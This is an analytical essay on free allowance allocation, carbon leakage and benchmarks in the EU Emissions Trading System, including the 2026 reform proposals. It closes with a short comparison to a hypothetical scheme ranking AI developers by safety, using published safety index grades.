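That difference should determine who gets the allowances. Suppose two plants have 1,000 workers each and there are 200,000 allowances to share between them. The first plant has a 2 percent chance of leaving, with or without free allowances. The second has a 20 percent chance if it gets none, 10 percent if it gets 100,000 and 4 percent if it gets 200,000. An equal split gives an expected loss of 120 jobs, 20 at the first plant and 100 at the second. Giving everything to the second plant reduces the expected loss to 60. In general, the best distribution is one where moving an allowance from one plant to another would not reduce the expected damage.

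By this standard, Martin and colleagues found that the EU's rules substantially overcompensated industry for the risk of relocation. Distributing the same number of allowances efficiently would have cut the total risk to jobs by more than half.

The interviews recorded what managers expected in 2009, when allowances were far cheaper than €80. Managers also had some reason to exaggerate, since they knew that companies were lobbying for free allowances. Exaggeration would make the low average more convincing, but it could have distorted the comparison between firms. A government could not allocate allowances by repeating the survey, because every manager would then report a high risk. It would have to use data that companies can't easily manipulate.

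A companion study by the same researchers, *On the Empirical Content of Carbon Leakage Criteria in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2014), tested the EU's criteria. Among almost 400 regulated firms, those in sectors with high emissions per euro of value added reported a higher risk of moving, but those in trade-intensive sectors did not. The researchers estimated that two simple changes to the criteria could raise up to €3 billion a year in extra auction revenue without increasing the risk of leakage. The Phase 4 test partly follows this evidence. Trade intensity alone no longer qualifies a sector, but it still has as much weight as emissions intensity.

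### The auditors and the Commission

The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and policies, also criticised the targeting. In Special Report 18/2020, *The EU's Emissions Trading System*, it argued that free allowances should go to the industries least able to pass carbon costs on to customers, and found that they were not targeted this way. A company that can raise its prices without losing business has little reason to leave the EU, and it can profit from free allowances by charging customers for a carbon cost it never paid.

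In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission considered a "tiered approach" that would have given the most exposed sectors more free allowances than the others on the list. The 2023 reform instead kept a single list and added conditions for individual plants.

In July 2026 the Commission proposed a reform that would move further from the auditors' advice. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2026) 616) would keep the current list, which dates from 2019, until 2040 without updating it. The Commission justifies this on the grounds that it saves companies paperwork, which is a weak reason for a subsidy of this size. It values the free allowances issued since 2013 at €255 billion, almost as much as the €270 billion raised at auction. Trade patterns could also change a great deal by 2040.

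The same document concedes that free allocation has not led to "transformational change" in many sectors, including steel, cement and chemicals. It is less clear how much free allowances held back investment. In April 2026, the Commission's internal review board criticised a draft of the impact assessment for not sufficiently quantifying the allowances' effect on emissions and investment. The Commission says it added evidence in response.

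### Whether production moved abroad

Several studies have looked for carbon leakage and found little. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined trade flows up to 2011. They found no evidence that imports had risen in the sectors with the highest carbon costs, as would be expected if the system had driven production abroad.

Companies might also move production between their own factories. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) used data on where 1,122 companies emitted greenhouse gases between 2007 and 2014. It found that companies covered by the system did not shift emissions from Europe to other regions.

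In *Does the EU Emissions Trading System Induce Investment Leakage?* (2019), Koch and Basse Mama found a partial exception. German multinationals covered by the system did not, on average, invest more outside the EU because of it. A small group did, mainly in industries such as machinery, where factories are relatively easy to move. These companies emit little, so their departure would matter more for jobs than for the climate. Cement and steel companies emit far more, but their plants are expensive and hard to relocate.

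These results may mean that carbon costs were too small to make companies move, or that free allowances prevented them from moving. The studies can't fully separate the two explanations. Allowances were cheap for most of the period, and most industrial plants received free allowances for a large part of their emissions.

The findings are therefore little evidence of what would happen at €80 per allowance without free allocation. In the cement example, a company might then save €56 in carbon costs by importing a tonne of clinker, far more than an older estimate of the shipping cost. Some protection for clinker seems justified at that price, but the same reasoning doesn't justify full protection for 94 percent of industrial emissions.

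### Conditions for individual plants

The leakage factor applies to every plant in a sector, but a few newer rules depend on a plant's own rank or effort. One exempts the cleanest plants from the correction factor, though this exemption currently has no effect. Another cuts a plant's free allocation by 20 percent if its emissions intensity is above the 80th percentile of its product benchmark curve, unless it has an approved climate-neutrality plan.

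A clinker plant in the worst fifth that makes 1 million tonnes a year would lose about 128,000 allowances in 2026, worth €10 million. That is almost as much as the difference in carbon costs between the two cement plants. But the operator can avoid the penalty by writing a plan, which costs far less than a new kiln, so the main effect is probably that operators write plans. The rule's value then depends on whether the authorities enforce the plans' targets.

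Because the rule depends on rank, a fifth of the plants on each curve will be above the threshold however clean they become. On a curve of four plants, one always has to write a plan. The penalty could apply even to a plant that emits less than its benchmark, and many makers of recovered paper pulp emit less than theirs.

A plant can also lose 20 percent of its free allowances if it doesn't carry out the recommendations of an energy audit. The directive exempts measures that take more than three years to pay for themselves or are disproportionately expensive. Most of the remaining measures should be profitable anyway, so the rule mainly affects companies that have overlooked savings or lack the staff or money to act on them.

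The penalty does not depend on what the audit recommended. The clinker plant would lose the same €10 million a year for ignoring a €50,000 repair as for ignoring a €5 million heat exchanger. The two penalties are also not cumulative, so a plant that has already lost 20 percent of its free allowances for lacking a climate-neutrality plan loses nothing more for ignoring its energy audit.

District heating plants receive 30 percent of the benchmark amount unconditionally and can get another 30 percent between 2026 and 2030 if they invest at least the value of the extra allowances in cutting emissions.

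The November 2026 deal will return to industry 28 million allowances that the authorities had withheld from plants that missed the conditions on energy audits or climate plans. This is the only published figure that indicates the scale of these failures. If each plant lost 20 percent of its allowances, the plants would together have been entitled to 140 million, or roughly 6 percent of the total free allocation of about 2.3 billion for 2026-2030.

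That figure doesn't show whether the other 94 percent did anything they would not have done anyway. Some had no audit recommendations to carry out, and most were below the 80th percentile. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, concludes in *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) that the conditions have so far given companies "only a very limited incentive" to decarbonise. The fact sheet has no figures for individual plants, but its conclusion is plausible because operators can meet one condition largely with paperwork and the other with investments that mostly pay for themselves.

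### The phase-out in sectors covered by CBAM

CBAM covers cement, steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen. The multiplier on their free allowances falls as the import charge rises, so that importers and European producers face similar carbon costs.

In July 2026, the Commission proposed to slow this reduction from 2028 by giving back 15 percent of the allowances that the multiplier removes.

| Year | Multiplier under current law | Proposed multiplier |
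|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2027 | 95% | 95% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 81% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% |
| 2031 | 39% | 48% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2033 | 14% | 27% |
| 2034-2037 | 0% | 15% |
| 2038 | 0% | 0% |

If the benchmark stayed at 0.656, a plant that makes 1 million tonnes of clinker a year would receive about 692,000 extra allowances over the whole period, worth €55 million. That is slightly more than one full year's free allocation.

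The Commission justifies the delay by the remaining risk of carbon leakage. CBAM does leave a gap, since it charges imports but doesn't compensate European companies for their carbon costs when they export. But the proposal gives the extra allowances to all production in these sectors, including cement that never leaves the country.

The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, objects that the delay could damage the EU's credibility with investors and trading partners (Dwyer, 2026, *Q&A*). A company that built a low-carbon plant expecting its rivals to pay the full carbon price by 2034 would still have the same cost advantage per tonne, because it also receives the extra allowances. But its rivals would have more money to keep old plants open, and importers would face a lower charge for longer.

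The phase-out also weakens any condition attached to free allowances. When the multiplier is 15 percent, a penalty of one-fifth of a plant's allocation is only 3 percent of the benchmark amount. For the clinker plant, the penalty would be worth €1.6 million a year.

### Investment in return for free allowances

The Commission wants to replace the existing conditions with an investment requirement from 2031. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, described the idea as "free allocation does not mean free cash", according to S&P Global. Companies would have to spend an amount equal to the full value of their free allowances on cutting emissions in the EU.

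The proposal would divide each plant's allocation for a five-year period into two parts:

1. The plant would receive 80 percent in yearly instalments once the authorities had approved its investment plan.
2. It would receive the remaining 20 percent only after the authorities had confirmed that it had made the investment and achieved a "significant" cut in emissions.

Suppose a glassworks is entitled to 100,000 free allowances a year. At €80 each, these are worth €40 million over five years, so it has to invest €40 million. It receives allowances worth €32 million based on the plan and the remaining €8 million worth after verification.

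If the glassworks never makes the investment, it keeps the €32 million because, as the Clean Air Task Force points out, the proposal has no general way to recover it. The company loses only the other 20 percent, worth €8 million. The condition therefore changes its decision only if the project would otherwise lose less than €8 million, after counting the allowances the company saves by emitting less.

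The wait reduces the incentive further. Authorities would have up to two years after the period ends to check the investment, so the allowances for 2031-2035 might not arrive until 2037. If the company discounts future income by 8 percent a year, €8 million received four years after the investment is worth €5.9 million.

Much also depends on rules the Commission has not written yet, which would define what counts as a significant cut and which costs are eligible. The proposal allows operating costs as well as capital spending, so a company might be able to count money it would have spent anyway.

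Plants could form a pool and meet the requirement together, as long as the pool invested the full value of all its members' free allowances. This suits companies that want to concentrate their spending on one large project, such as carbon capture at a single cement works. It also allows for sites that lack a strong enough electricity connection or a CO2 pipeline.

Under a separate clause, a company that moves its production outside the EU would have to repay the first part of its allowances for that five-year period. This addresses leakage more directly than the list does, because it penalises companies that move instead of giving nearly all companies free allowances to stay. The clause may be hard to enforce when a company closes a plant for several reasons and expands abroad a few years later.

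### An exemption for the leaders

The most efficient ten percent of plants would receive all their free allowances on the normal schedule without having to make a plan or invest. The exemption would also cover plants with zero or very low emissions. The exemption is reasonable, since a nitric acid plant that has already destroyed nearly all its nitrous oxide has little left to invest in.

The exemption would give plants a new reason to be among the leaders. Under the update formula, a sole leader can lose more free allowances by cutting its emissions than it saves. The exemption would partly offset this for a plant that has to improve to enter the top ten percent, but not for one that is already safely there.

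It would also create a sharp boundary. On a curve of 191 clinker plants, the nineteenth would be exempt, while the twentieth might have to invest about €75 million over 2031-2035 or lose allowances worth €15 million, even if their emissions were almost identical. Operators do not know their competitors' exact emissions when they decide whether to invest, so they could not be sure whether they would be exempt.

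The timing limits the incentive in the first period. The proposal bases the exemption for 2031-2035 on the same 2026 and 2027 data as the benchmarks, and 2026 will be over before the directive can become law. Most plants that qualify will therefore do so because of investments they have already made, much like the nitric acid plants that received surplus allowances for old catalysts.

The proposal would also end the special penalty for plants above the 80th percentile. From 2031, a plant in the worst fifth would face the same investment condition as one just outside the top ten percent.

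### Parliament's version

BusinessEurope, which represents employers, told Carbon Brief that the new conditions could increase bureaucracy. The campaign group Climate Action Network Europe said that extending free allowances to 2038 would reward delay. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that the wider reform would create far more allowances than companies are likely to need in 2031-2040. If this surplus lowered the allowance price, companies would have to invest less, because the investment requirement depends on the value of their free allowances. At €40 per allowance, the glassworks would have to invest only €20 million.

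The European Parliament's Environment Committee adopted its position on 7 December 2026 by 54 votes to 31, with two abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The committee wants to tighten the investment condition over time. A plan alone would secure 95 percent of a company's free allowances in 2031 but none by 2040, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026). If that share fell in equal steps, an average of 26 percent of the allowances would depend on verified investment in 2031-2035 and 79 percent in 2036-2040. A company could no longer keep most of its free allowances without carrying out its plan, though it would have up to three more years if it was waiting for hydrogen, carbon storage or a grid connection.

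The committee would also give top performers 10 percent more free allowances and the least efficient companies fewer. Unlike the benchmark, this would be an extra reward for low emissions. If the cleaner of the two cement plants qualified, it would receive up to 65,600 extra allowances a year, worth €5.2 million before the CBAM multiplier. Its advantage over the dirtier plant would then be larger than under full auctioning. If the bonus depended on a fixed cut-off, it would have the same weakness as the exemption, since a small difference in emissions could decide who receives it.

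The committee proposes to protect exporters' goods sold to countries without a comparable carbon price, up to the equivalent of 114 million allowances. That would address the gap in CBAM more precisely than extra allowances for all production. But the committee also wants a more gradual phase-out than the Commission proposed.

None of this is law yet. The full Parliament expected to vote later in December, and Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reported continued opposition from the centre right. Parliament must then negotiate with the member states. Ireland, which chairs their meetings until the end of 2026, had hoped to finish the negotiations by then, but the EU institutions' joint target is the first quarter of 2027.

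## What plant and firm data show about the reward for cleaner production

In the two-plant cement example, the benchmark preserved the cleaner plant's lower carbon bill, did not change the gain from cutting one more tonne of emissions, and had an uncertain effect on investment and market share. Real plants also differ in output, fuel and how generously their governments once allocated allowances to them. Studies of the 2013 switch to benchmarks suggest that allowances moved towards cleaner industries, but that a plant's output often mattered more than its emissions per tonne. The best evidence on emissions and investment comes from years before the benchmarks applied.

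### Who lost allowances in 2013

*Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3* (Lecourt, Pallière and Sartor, 2013) compares governments' planned allocations for 2013-2020 with what the same plants received in 2008-2012. It covers about 3,800 industrial plants in 20 countries. It leaves out chemicals and non-ferrous metals because the system began to cover more of those industries' emissions in 2013.

Free allocation to these plants fell by 20.6 percent on average, before the correction factor. That factor cut most plants' allocations by a further 11.6 percent on average, which would bring the total fall to about 30 percent. If the old allocations had continued, reduced in line with the cap, plants would have received 670 million more free allowances over the eight years.

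The losses varied widely within each industry. Differences between plants in the same country accounted for most of that variation, from 56 percent for coke to around 90 percent for glass, steel and paper. Governments had previously adjusted each plant's allocation for its fuel and operating pattern, which kept differences within a country small. The benchmark removed those adjustments, so a glassworks was likely to gain or lose most relative to other glassworks in the same country.

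The researchers could not test directly whether cleaner plants did better, because no public source gave each plant's emissions per tonne of product. Instead, they studied national industries, such as one country's cement industry, with 41 observations from cement, steel and paper. They used a regression to estimate how far several characteristics of an industry explained its change in free allocation.

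Industries that burned dirtier fuel lost more. Each additional tonne of CO2 per tonne of oil equivalent was associated with a loss about 8 percentage points larger. By that estimate, an industry burning only hard coal would have lost about 14 percentage points more than one burning only natural gas. Industries with higher process emissions per tonne also lost more, though this estimate is less certain. Energy use per tonne made no detectable difference.

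Lecourt and colleagues conclude that at least 30 percent of the differences between countries fit the benchmarks' two aims, which were to reward efficient plants and to treat countries alike. Equal treatment seems to account for the larger share. The carbon content of fuel explained only 8 percent of the variation by itself, and adding a measure of how generous each allocation had been in 2008 raised this to 22 percent.

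The link with cleaner fuel also follows almost automatically from the change of formula, because dirtier industries were bound to lose relative to cleaner ones once their own past emissions no longer counted. The regression is a useful check that governments applied the rules as intended, but it does not measure whether any plant later changed its behaviour.

### The effect of output

A plant's need to buy allowances in Phase 3 depended heavily on how much it produced compared with its reference years. The table shows the share of plants whose emissions exceeded their free allocation in 2008. It also shows the share that Lecourt and colleagues expected in Phase 3 if emissions stayed at their level in 2011, when demand was weak, and if they returned to their level in the reference years.

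| | 2008 | Phase 3, emissions as in 2011 | Phase 3, emissions as in reference years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 22% | 24% | 83% |
| Lime | 22% | 33% | 66% |
| Iron and steel | 29% | 28% | 50% |
| Pulp and paper | 31% | 56% | 65% |
| Glass | 37% | 67% | 81% |
| Refineries | 41% | 59% | 77% |

Either a quarter or four-fifths of cement plants would have been short of allowances, depending on the construction market, even with the same kilns and the same benchmark.

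Stenqvist and Åhman (2016), in *Free allocation in the 3rd EU ETS period*, found this effect in national data. Under the same benchmark, British cement plants received about 20 percent more allowances for 2013 than they had needed in 2012, while Swedish plants received 20 percent fewer. British output had fallen by a quarter since 2008, whereas Swedish emissions had grown since 2005, probably because output had grown too.

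The two cement plants show how this can hide the reward for cleaner production. Under the Phase 3 benchmark of 0.766, each would have received 766,000 allowances before the correction factor. Suppose the cleaner plant runs at full output and the dirtier one at 60 percent. The cleaner plant emits 700,000 tonnes and has 66,000 allowances left over. The dirtier plant emits 510,000 tonnes and has 256,000 left over, so it would earn almost four times as much from selling its surplus.

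Sartor, Pallière and Lecourt (2014) similarly found in *Benchmark-based allocations in EU ETS Phase 3* that benchmarks made the treatment of cement competitors in different countries much more even, but that basing allocations on past output left considerable scope for windfall gains. The Phase 4 rules have since removed most of that scope.

### Sweden's paper mills

Stenqvist and Åhman found the largest reward for low emissions at Swedish pulp and paper mills, which received 4.5 million allowances for 2013, almost five times their emissions and twice their previous allocation. At €5 per allowance, roughly the price at the time, the surplus was worth about €18 million a year.

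Biomass supplied about 90 percent of the fuel in Swedish mills, 50 percent in French mills and 5 percent in British mills. Swedish mills had the largest allowance surpluses, followed by French and then British mills. French mills were likely to emit only 50 to 70 percent of their allocation. British mills' allocation fell by 16 percent, and more than half of the mills lost allowances.

Swedish mills halved their fossil CO2 emissions between 2005 and 2012 while making about as much pulp and paper as before, but they had started to abandon fossil fuels in the 1970s. Their emissions had been below the level of their 2013 allocation since the early 1980s, so much of their surplus allowances rewarded decisions that managers had made thirty years before the benchmarks existed.

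The reward also depended on how companies had arranged their production. Many large Swedish mills make pulp and paper on one site and get steam from the pulping process, while the Commission had tested the paper benchmarks on mills that make a single product. The ten largest producers emitted on average only 20 percent of their allocation. Six of the ten smallest were stand-alone mills that probably had to buy allowances. Five newsprint mills together received 1.25 million allowances and emitted 200,000 tonnes. They were due to keep the full surplus even though analysts expected their output to be 20 to 30 percent below its 2007 level.

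### How much the lower bill was worth

Industry as a whole hardly paid for its emissions in these years. Between 2008 and 2019, the fifteen most carbon-intensive industrial sectors in 19 countries received 37 million more free allowances than they needed to cover their emissions, according to CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* (2021).

That total includes five years of allocation by the older method. EU cement and lime plants alone built up a surplus of 282 million allowances in 2008-2012, according to Stenqvist and Åhman, so industry probably received far fewer allowances than it needed after 2013 and used up its surplus. A plant that uses surplus allowances still gains as much from cleaner production as one that has to buy them.

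For most of Phase 3, that saving was small. According to the European Commission, the average leading clinker plant in 2016-2017 emitted 0.094 tonnes less per tonne of clinker than the median plant, a gap worth €0.47 per tonne at €5 per allowance. The gap for ammonia was 0.344 tonnes, worth €1.72. At €80 per allowance, the gaps are worth €7.52 for clinker and €27.52 for ammonia, so the advantage grows sixteenfold even if the benchmark stays the same.

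### Whether free allowances change emissions

Economic theory predicts that the number of free allowances a company holds has no effect on how much it emits. If a plant makes *q* tonnes of product and emits *e* tonnes of CO2, its profit is:

profit = *p* × *q* − *C*(*q*, *e*) − *P* × (*e* − *A*)

Here *p* is the product's price, *C* is the cost of making *q* tonnes while emitting only *e*, *P* is the allowance price and *A* is the number of free allowances. If *A* is fixed, each extra free allowance raises profit by *P* whatever the plant does. The company still gains by cutting emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost *P*. Economists call this the independence property.

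In Phase 4, a plant's free allocation, *A*, rises with its output, which encourages production. But for a given output, the plant still gains the allowance price, *P*, for each tonne of CO2 it avoids.

Companies may not reason this way. Stenqvist and Åhman cite interviews with 429 manufacturers, a third of which regarded their free allowances as a target to comply with rather than an asset to sell for profit. Such a company may look for emission cuts only when it runs short of allowances. If so, a stricter benchmark would make dirtier plants do more, and full auctioning would probably have a stronger effect. A leading plant with a surplus would be under no pressure to cut further, although in theory it has as much to gain from the next cut as any other plant.

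Statistical studies disagree about whether free allocation affects how far companies cut emissions. Abrell, Ndoye and Zachmann studied more than 2,000 European companies from 2005 to 2008 and found that a company's initial allocation affected how far it cut emissions. Lecourt and colleagues read their results as evidence that generous free allocation weakened the incentive outside the power sector. The weakness in this evidence is that governments chose the allocations and may have given more to companies that expected to grow, which would have cut less anyway.

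A 2023 study by Aleksandar Zaklan, *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, used a rule change that individual companies had not influenced to test whether free allowances affect emissions. In 2013, power producers in most of the EU lost their free allowances, while those in several eastern member states could keep some. Consistent with the theory, Zaklan found no sign that the loss changed power producers' emissions overall.

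I find this design more convincing than a comparison of allocations that governments negotiated with each company, but its result may not carry over to industry. Power companies trade fuel, electricity and allowances every day and include the carbon price in their bids, while a brickworks may have one person who deals with allowances once a year. Among industrial plants, the clearest response to an allocation rule is still the extra clinker that some cement companies made to stay above an output threshold.

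### Why the benchmark's own effect is hard to isolate

None of these studies measures how benchmarks affected emissions, and no published study appears to have isolated that effect. The 2013 switch to benchmarks affected every industrial plant in the system at once, so there is no similar group of plants that kept the old method to compare with.

To test whether the amount of free allocation matters, researchers could compare plants that gained allowances in 2013 with plants that lost them. The theory predicts no difference. The main benefit of a benchmark is the assurance that cutting emissions will not reduce a plant's later allocation. All plants received this assurance gradually over the same period, between the 2009 law and the 2011 Decision. A company that cut its emissions in 2010 may have been responding to this assurance, the carbon price, or the recession.

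Comparing products that have strict benchmarks with products that have lenient ones doesn't solve the problem, because the cost of cutting emissions differs too much between products such as nitric acid and hot metal.

Limited data are another obstacle. Each installation's emissions are public, but its output usually is not, so researchers often cannot tell whether emissions fell because the plant became cleaner or because it produced less. With confidential access to the reports that operators now file for each sub-installation, researchers could at least follow the same plants over time. They could check whether leaders on short curves delay improvements until the data years are over, using plants on long curves as a comparison.

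### Carbon pricing before the benchmarks

There is good evidence that the trading system as a whole reduced industrial emissions. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), by Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and Ulrich Wagner, compares French manufacturers in the system with similar ones outside it and estimates that the system led regulated companies to cut their CO2 emissions by 14 to 16 percent. It finds no detectable loss of economic activity and no sign that companies outsourced their emissions. The companies invested in cleaner production instead.

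Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans used a similar method in a 2023 study of plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. They estimated that the system cut emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, again without harming companies' revenue or employment.

Both studies depend on matching each regulated plant with a similar unregulated one. Such matches exist for medium-sized factories, because the system covers combustion plants only above a size threshold. There are very few for blast furnaces or clinker kilns, because nearly all of these are in the system. The estimates therefore apply best to the kind of factory that later came under the heat benchmark, and less well to the industries with the largest product benchmarks.

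Both studies end in 2012, when companies still received free allowances under the national plans, so neither estimate can be an effect of allocation by benchmark. The studies suggest that the old method, despite its faults, did not stop companies from cutting their emissions substantially. Some companies may have expected future plans to ignore their recent emissions, or may have cared more about the immediate saving.

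Extending the same comparison beyond 2013 would not isolate the benchmark's effect, because plants inside the system also face a carbon price and have to measure their emissions. If regulated plants cut their emissions by 10 percent more than unregulated ones, the benchmark might account for half of that difference or none of it. To separate its effect, researchers would need to compare plants that face the same carbon price but receive free allowances under different rules.

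The carbon price was also weak for much of Phase 3. *Third Time’s a Charm?*, a study of that period, attributes the low prices of 2012-2017 to the economic crisis, unexpectedly large imports of international credits and the growth of renewable energy. Neither small emissions cuts by regulated plants in those years nor a strong response after prices rose would therefore be good evidence of whether benchmarks work.

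### Patents and new plants

In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared the patents of regulated companies with those of similar unregulated ones to test whether the system affected invention. It increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patenting. This raised low-carbon patenting across Europe by only about 1 percent, because most inventors work for companies outside the system.

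*Adopt or Innovate*, Calel's 2020 study of British companies, found that the system had encouraged low-carbon patents and research spending but had not necessarily reduced companies' emissions per unit of output in the short term. A company can profit from a patent without making its own plants cleaner, for instance by licensing it to others. Both studies cover the years before benchmarks, so they cannot show that a plant's rank on a curve encouraged anyone to invent or build anything.

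Stenqvist and Åhman summarise interview studies of paper companies in Italy, Sweden, Norway and Germany. The studies found some changes in organisation but little low-carbon innovation, and the carbon price was a minor factor in investment decisions. This is plausible, because a leading clinker plant's advantage was worth only €0.47 per tonne at the time.

Prices have since risen a great deal, but in its main reform proposal of July 2026, the European Commission still expects clean investments to lack "a bankable business case" in the near future. The *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanies three of the July 2026 proposals, including the main reform and the new heat and fuel benchmarks.

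It criticises free allocation for failing to transform heavy industry, but does not compare benchmarks with auctioning or with the older method. Carbon Market Watch goes further, saying that free allocation hampers decarbonisation. The evidence supports this in some cases, such as cement makers that lose allowances when they use less clinker. It is less clear that a fixed number of free allowances holds back investment in a cleaner kiln, because the owner saves the full carbon price with or without them.

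Governments could have auctioned the allowances and spent the money on clean plants, but they might not have spent it that way. According to the European Commission, only around 5 percent of the system's revenue directly supports decarbonisation in industries such as steel, chemicals and fertilisers.

### Comparing the curves over time

The European Commission's data also allow a rough comparison of leaders and ordinary plants, which the table shows in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of product. The median and output-weighted average come from the Commission's 2016-2017 curves, and the leaders' latest average comes from its 2026 Regulation. The Commission does not appear to have published full curves, medians or weighted averages for 2021-2022.

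| | Starting value | Leaders, 2016-2017 | Median, 2016-2017 | Weighted average, 2016-2017 | Leaders, 2021-2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cement clinker | 0.766 | 0.722 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.689 |
| Ammonia | 1.619 | 1.604 | 1.948 | 1.947 | 1.630 |
| Steam cracking | 0.702 | 0.693 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.657 |
| Float glass | 0.453 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.412 |
| Colourless glass bottles | 0.382 | 0.323 | 0.480 | 0.459 | 0.284 |
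| Aluminium | 1.514 | 1.484 | 1.604 | 1.641 | 1.489 |

(Steam cracking makes the basic ingredients of plastics.)

In 2016-2017, after four or five years of benchmarks, the median plant for each of the six products still emitted more than the starting value, which was meant to reflect the best plants of 2007-2008. The same is true of 33 of the 52 product benchmarks. The 19 exceptions include ten kinds of pulp and paper, as well as nitric and adipic acid. The median plant may still have improved, but the Commission's figures do not include a median for 2007-2008 to compare it with.

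The best plants improved less often on products whose benchmarks the Commission had cut most, the opposite of what one might expect if strict benchmarks pushed them to improve. In the first update, 29 products received the maximum cut of 24 percent. By 2021-2022, the average emissions intensity of the top ten percent had fallen for 10 of these products and risen for 17. Among the other 23 products, it had fallen for 15 and risen for 8. Changes in the accounting for heat and biomass probably distorted the averages for pulp and paper. Excluding those products, the average fell for 9 of the 18 that received the maximum cut.

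This doesn't show that strict benchmarks discourage progress. The new values took effect only in 2021, the first of the two years in the new data, so plants had little time to respond. Products received the maximum cut because their leaders seemed to have improved a lot by 2016-2017. Part of that improvement was probably measurement error or two unusually good years, and such gains tend to disappear in later data. Leaders whose emissions are already close to zero also have little room to improve.

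A falling average is no better as evidence that benchmarks work, because it can fall when dirty plants close. In the earlier curve of 40 plants, the best four emit 0.60, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76 tonnes and average 0.70. If the ten dirtiest plants shut down, the top ten percent shrinks to three plants, which average 0.68. The leaders appear to have improved by 3 percent, although no surviving plant has changed. The number of nitric acid plants on the curve fell from 83 to 57 between the first two rounds of data, and closures probably explain part of that. For ammonia and steam cracking, the figures also include emissions from electricity, so a cleaner power supply lowers them without any effort by the plant.

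The curves could be more useful for testing whether cleaner plants gain market share. The weighted average counts each plant by its output, while the plain average counts all plants equally. They are related as follows:

weighted average = plain average + sum over all plants of (share of output − 1/*n*) × (plant's intensity − plain average)

If cleaner plants produce more than dirtier ones, the production-weighted average of emissions intensity is lower than the plain average. This was the case for 42 of the 52 products in 2016-2017. The difference was only 1 percent for clinker, with a weighted average of 0.810 and a plain average of 0.818, but 20 percent for nitric acid. For uncoated fine paper, the plain average was five times the weighted one, probably because a few small plants had extreme values.

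Cleaner plants may have produced more because large plants often use energy more efficiently. A kiln that runs at half capacity also has higher emissions per tonne, because it still needs fuel to stay hot. At €5 per allowance, these explanations are more likely than cleaner plants winning customers through lower carbon costs.

A second set of averages would show whether the gap had widened as carbon prices rose. The Commission must already have the 2021-2022 data, because it used them to calculate the new benchmarks. But a wider gap could not show that benchmarks had shifted production to cleaner plants, because those plants would have the same cost advantage under full auctioning at the same carbon price.

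## Ranking AI developers by safety: what carries over

Nobody knows exactly how safe an advanced AI model has to be, so a regulator might base its standard on the best performers, as the EU did with cement and paper. Each year, it could rank the developers of the most capable models by safety and let the safest train larger models or release them sooner, while the others have to wait.

Rank would matter far more in this hypothetical scheme than in the EU ETS, where a plant's position on the curve does not decide whether it may operate. The dirtier of the two cement plants can keep operating by buying allowances, an option a low-ranked AI developer would not have. The nearest European equivalent is the proposal to give the most efficient ten percent of plants their free allowances without requiring them to invest in return.

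Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for a similar but voluntary approach, a "race to the top" in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the bar for the whole industry. This strategy relies on example and competition, without a regulator that gives the leader extra permission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's latest defence of it.

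### How developers are ranked now

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly grades the leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read evidence from public documents, test results and a company survey, then graded each company from A to F in each domain. They judged the companies against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades into a score from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

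The table combines these results with the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). "Existential safety" covers how developers prepare for AI that could escape human control.

| | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | B− | D+ |
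| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | D− | F |

The top three stayed in the same order, well ahead of the rest, so the experts can probably tell the leading group from the others. Lower ranks can change easily. In December 2025 only 0.19 points separated fourth-place xAI from eighth-place Alibaba, and by July xAI had dropped to seventh. If the regulator had let the top four train larger models, xAI would have qualified in December by 0.05 points over Z.ai. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the seven experts disagreed by more than that margin.

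Of the 37 indicators, 18 concern what companies write and disclose, with ten on information sharing, four on safety frameworks and four on governance. Another ten cover how companies assess risk and prepare for more dangerous systems. The nine indicators for current harms come closest to measuring outcomes, though some of that evidence probably comes from tests instead of real use.

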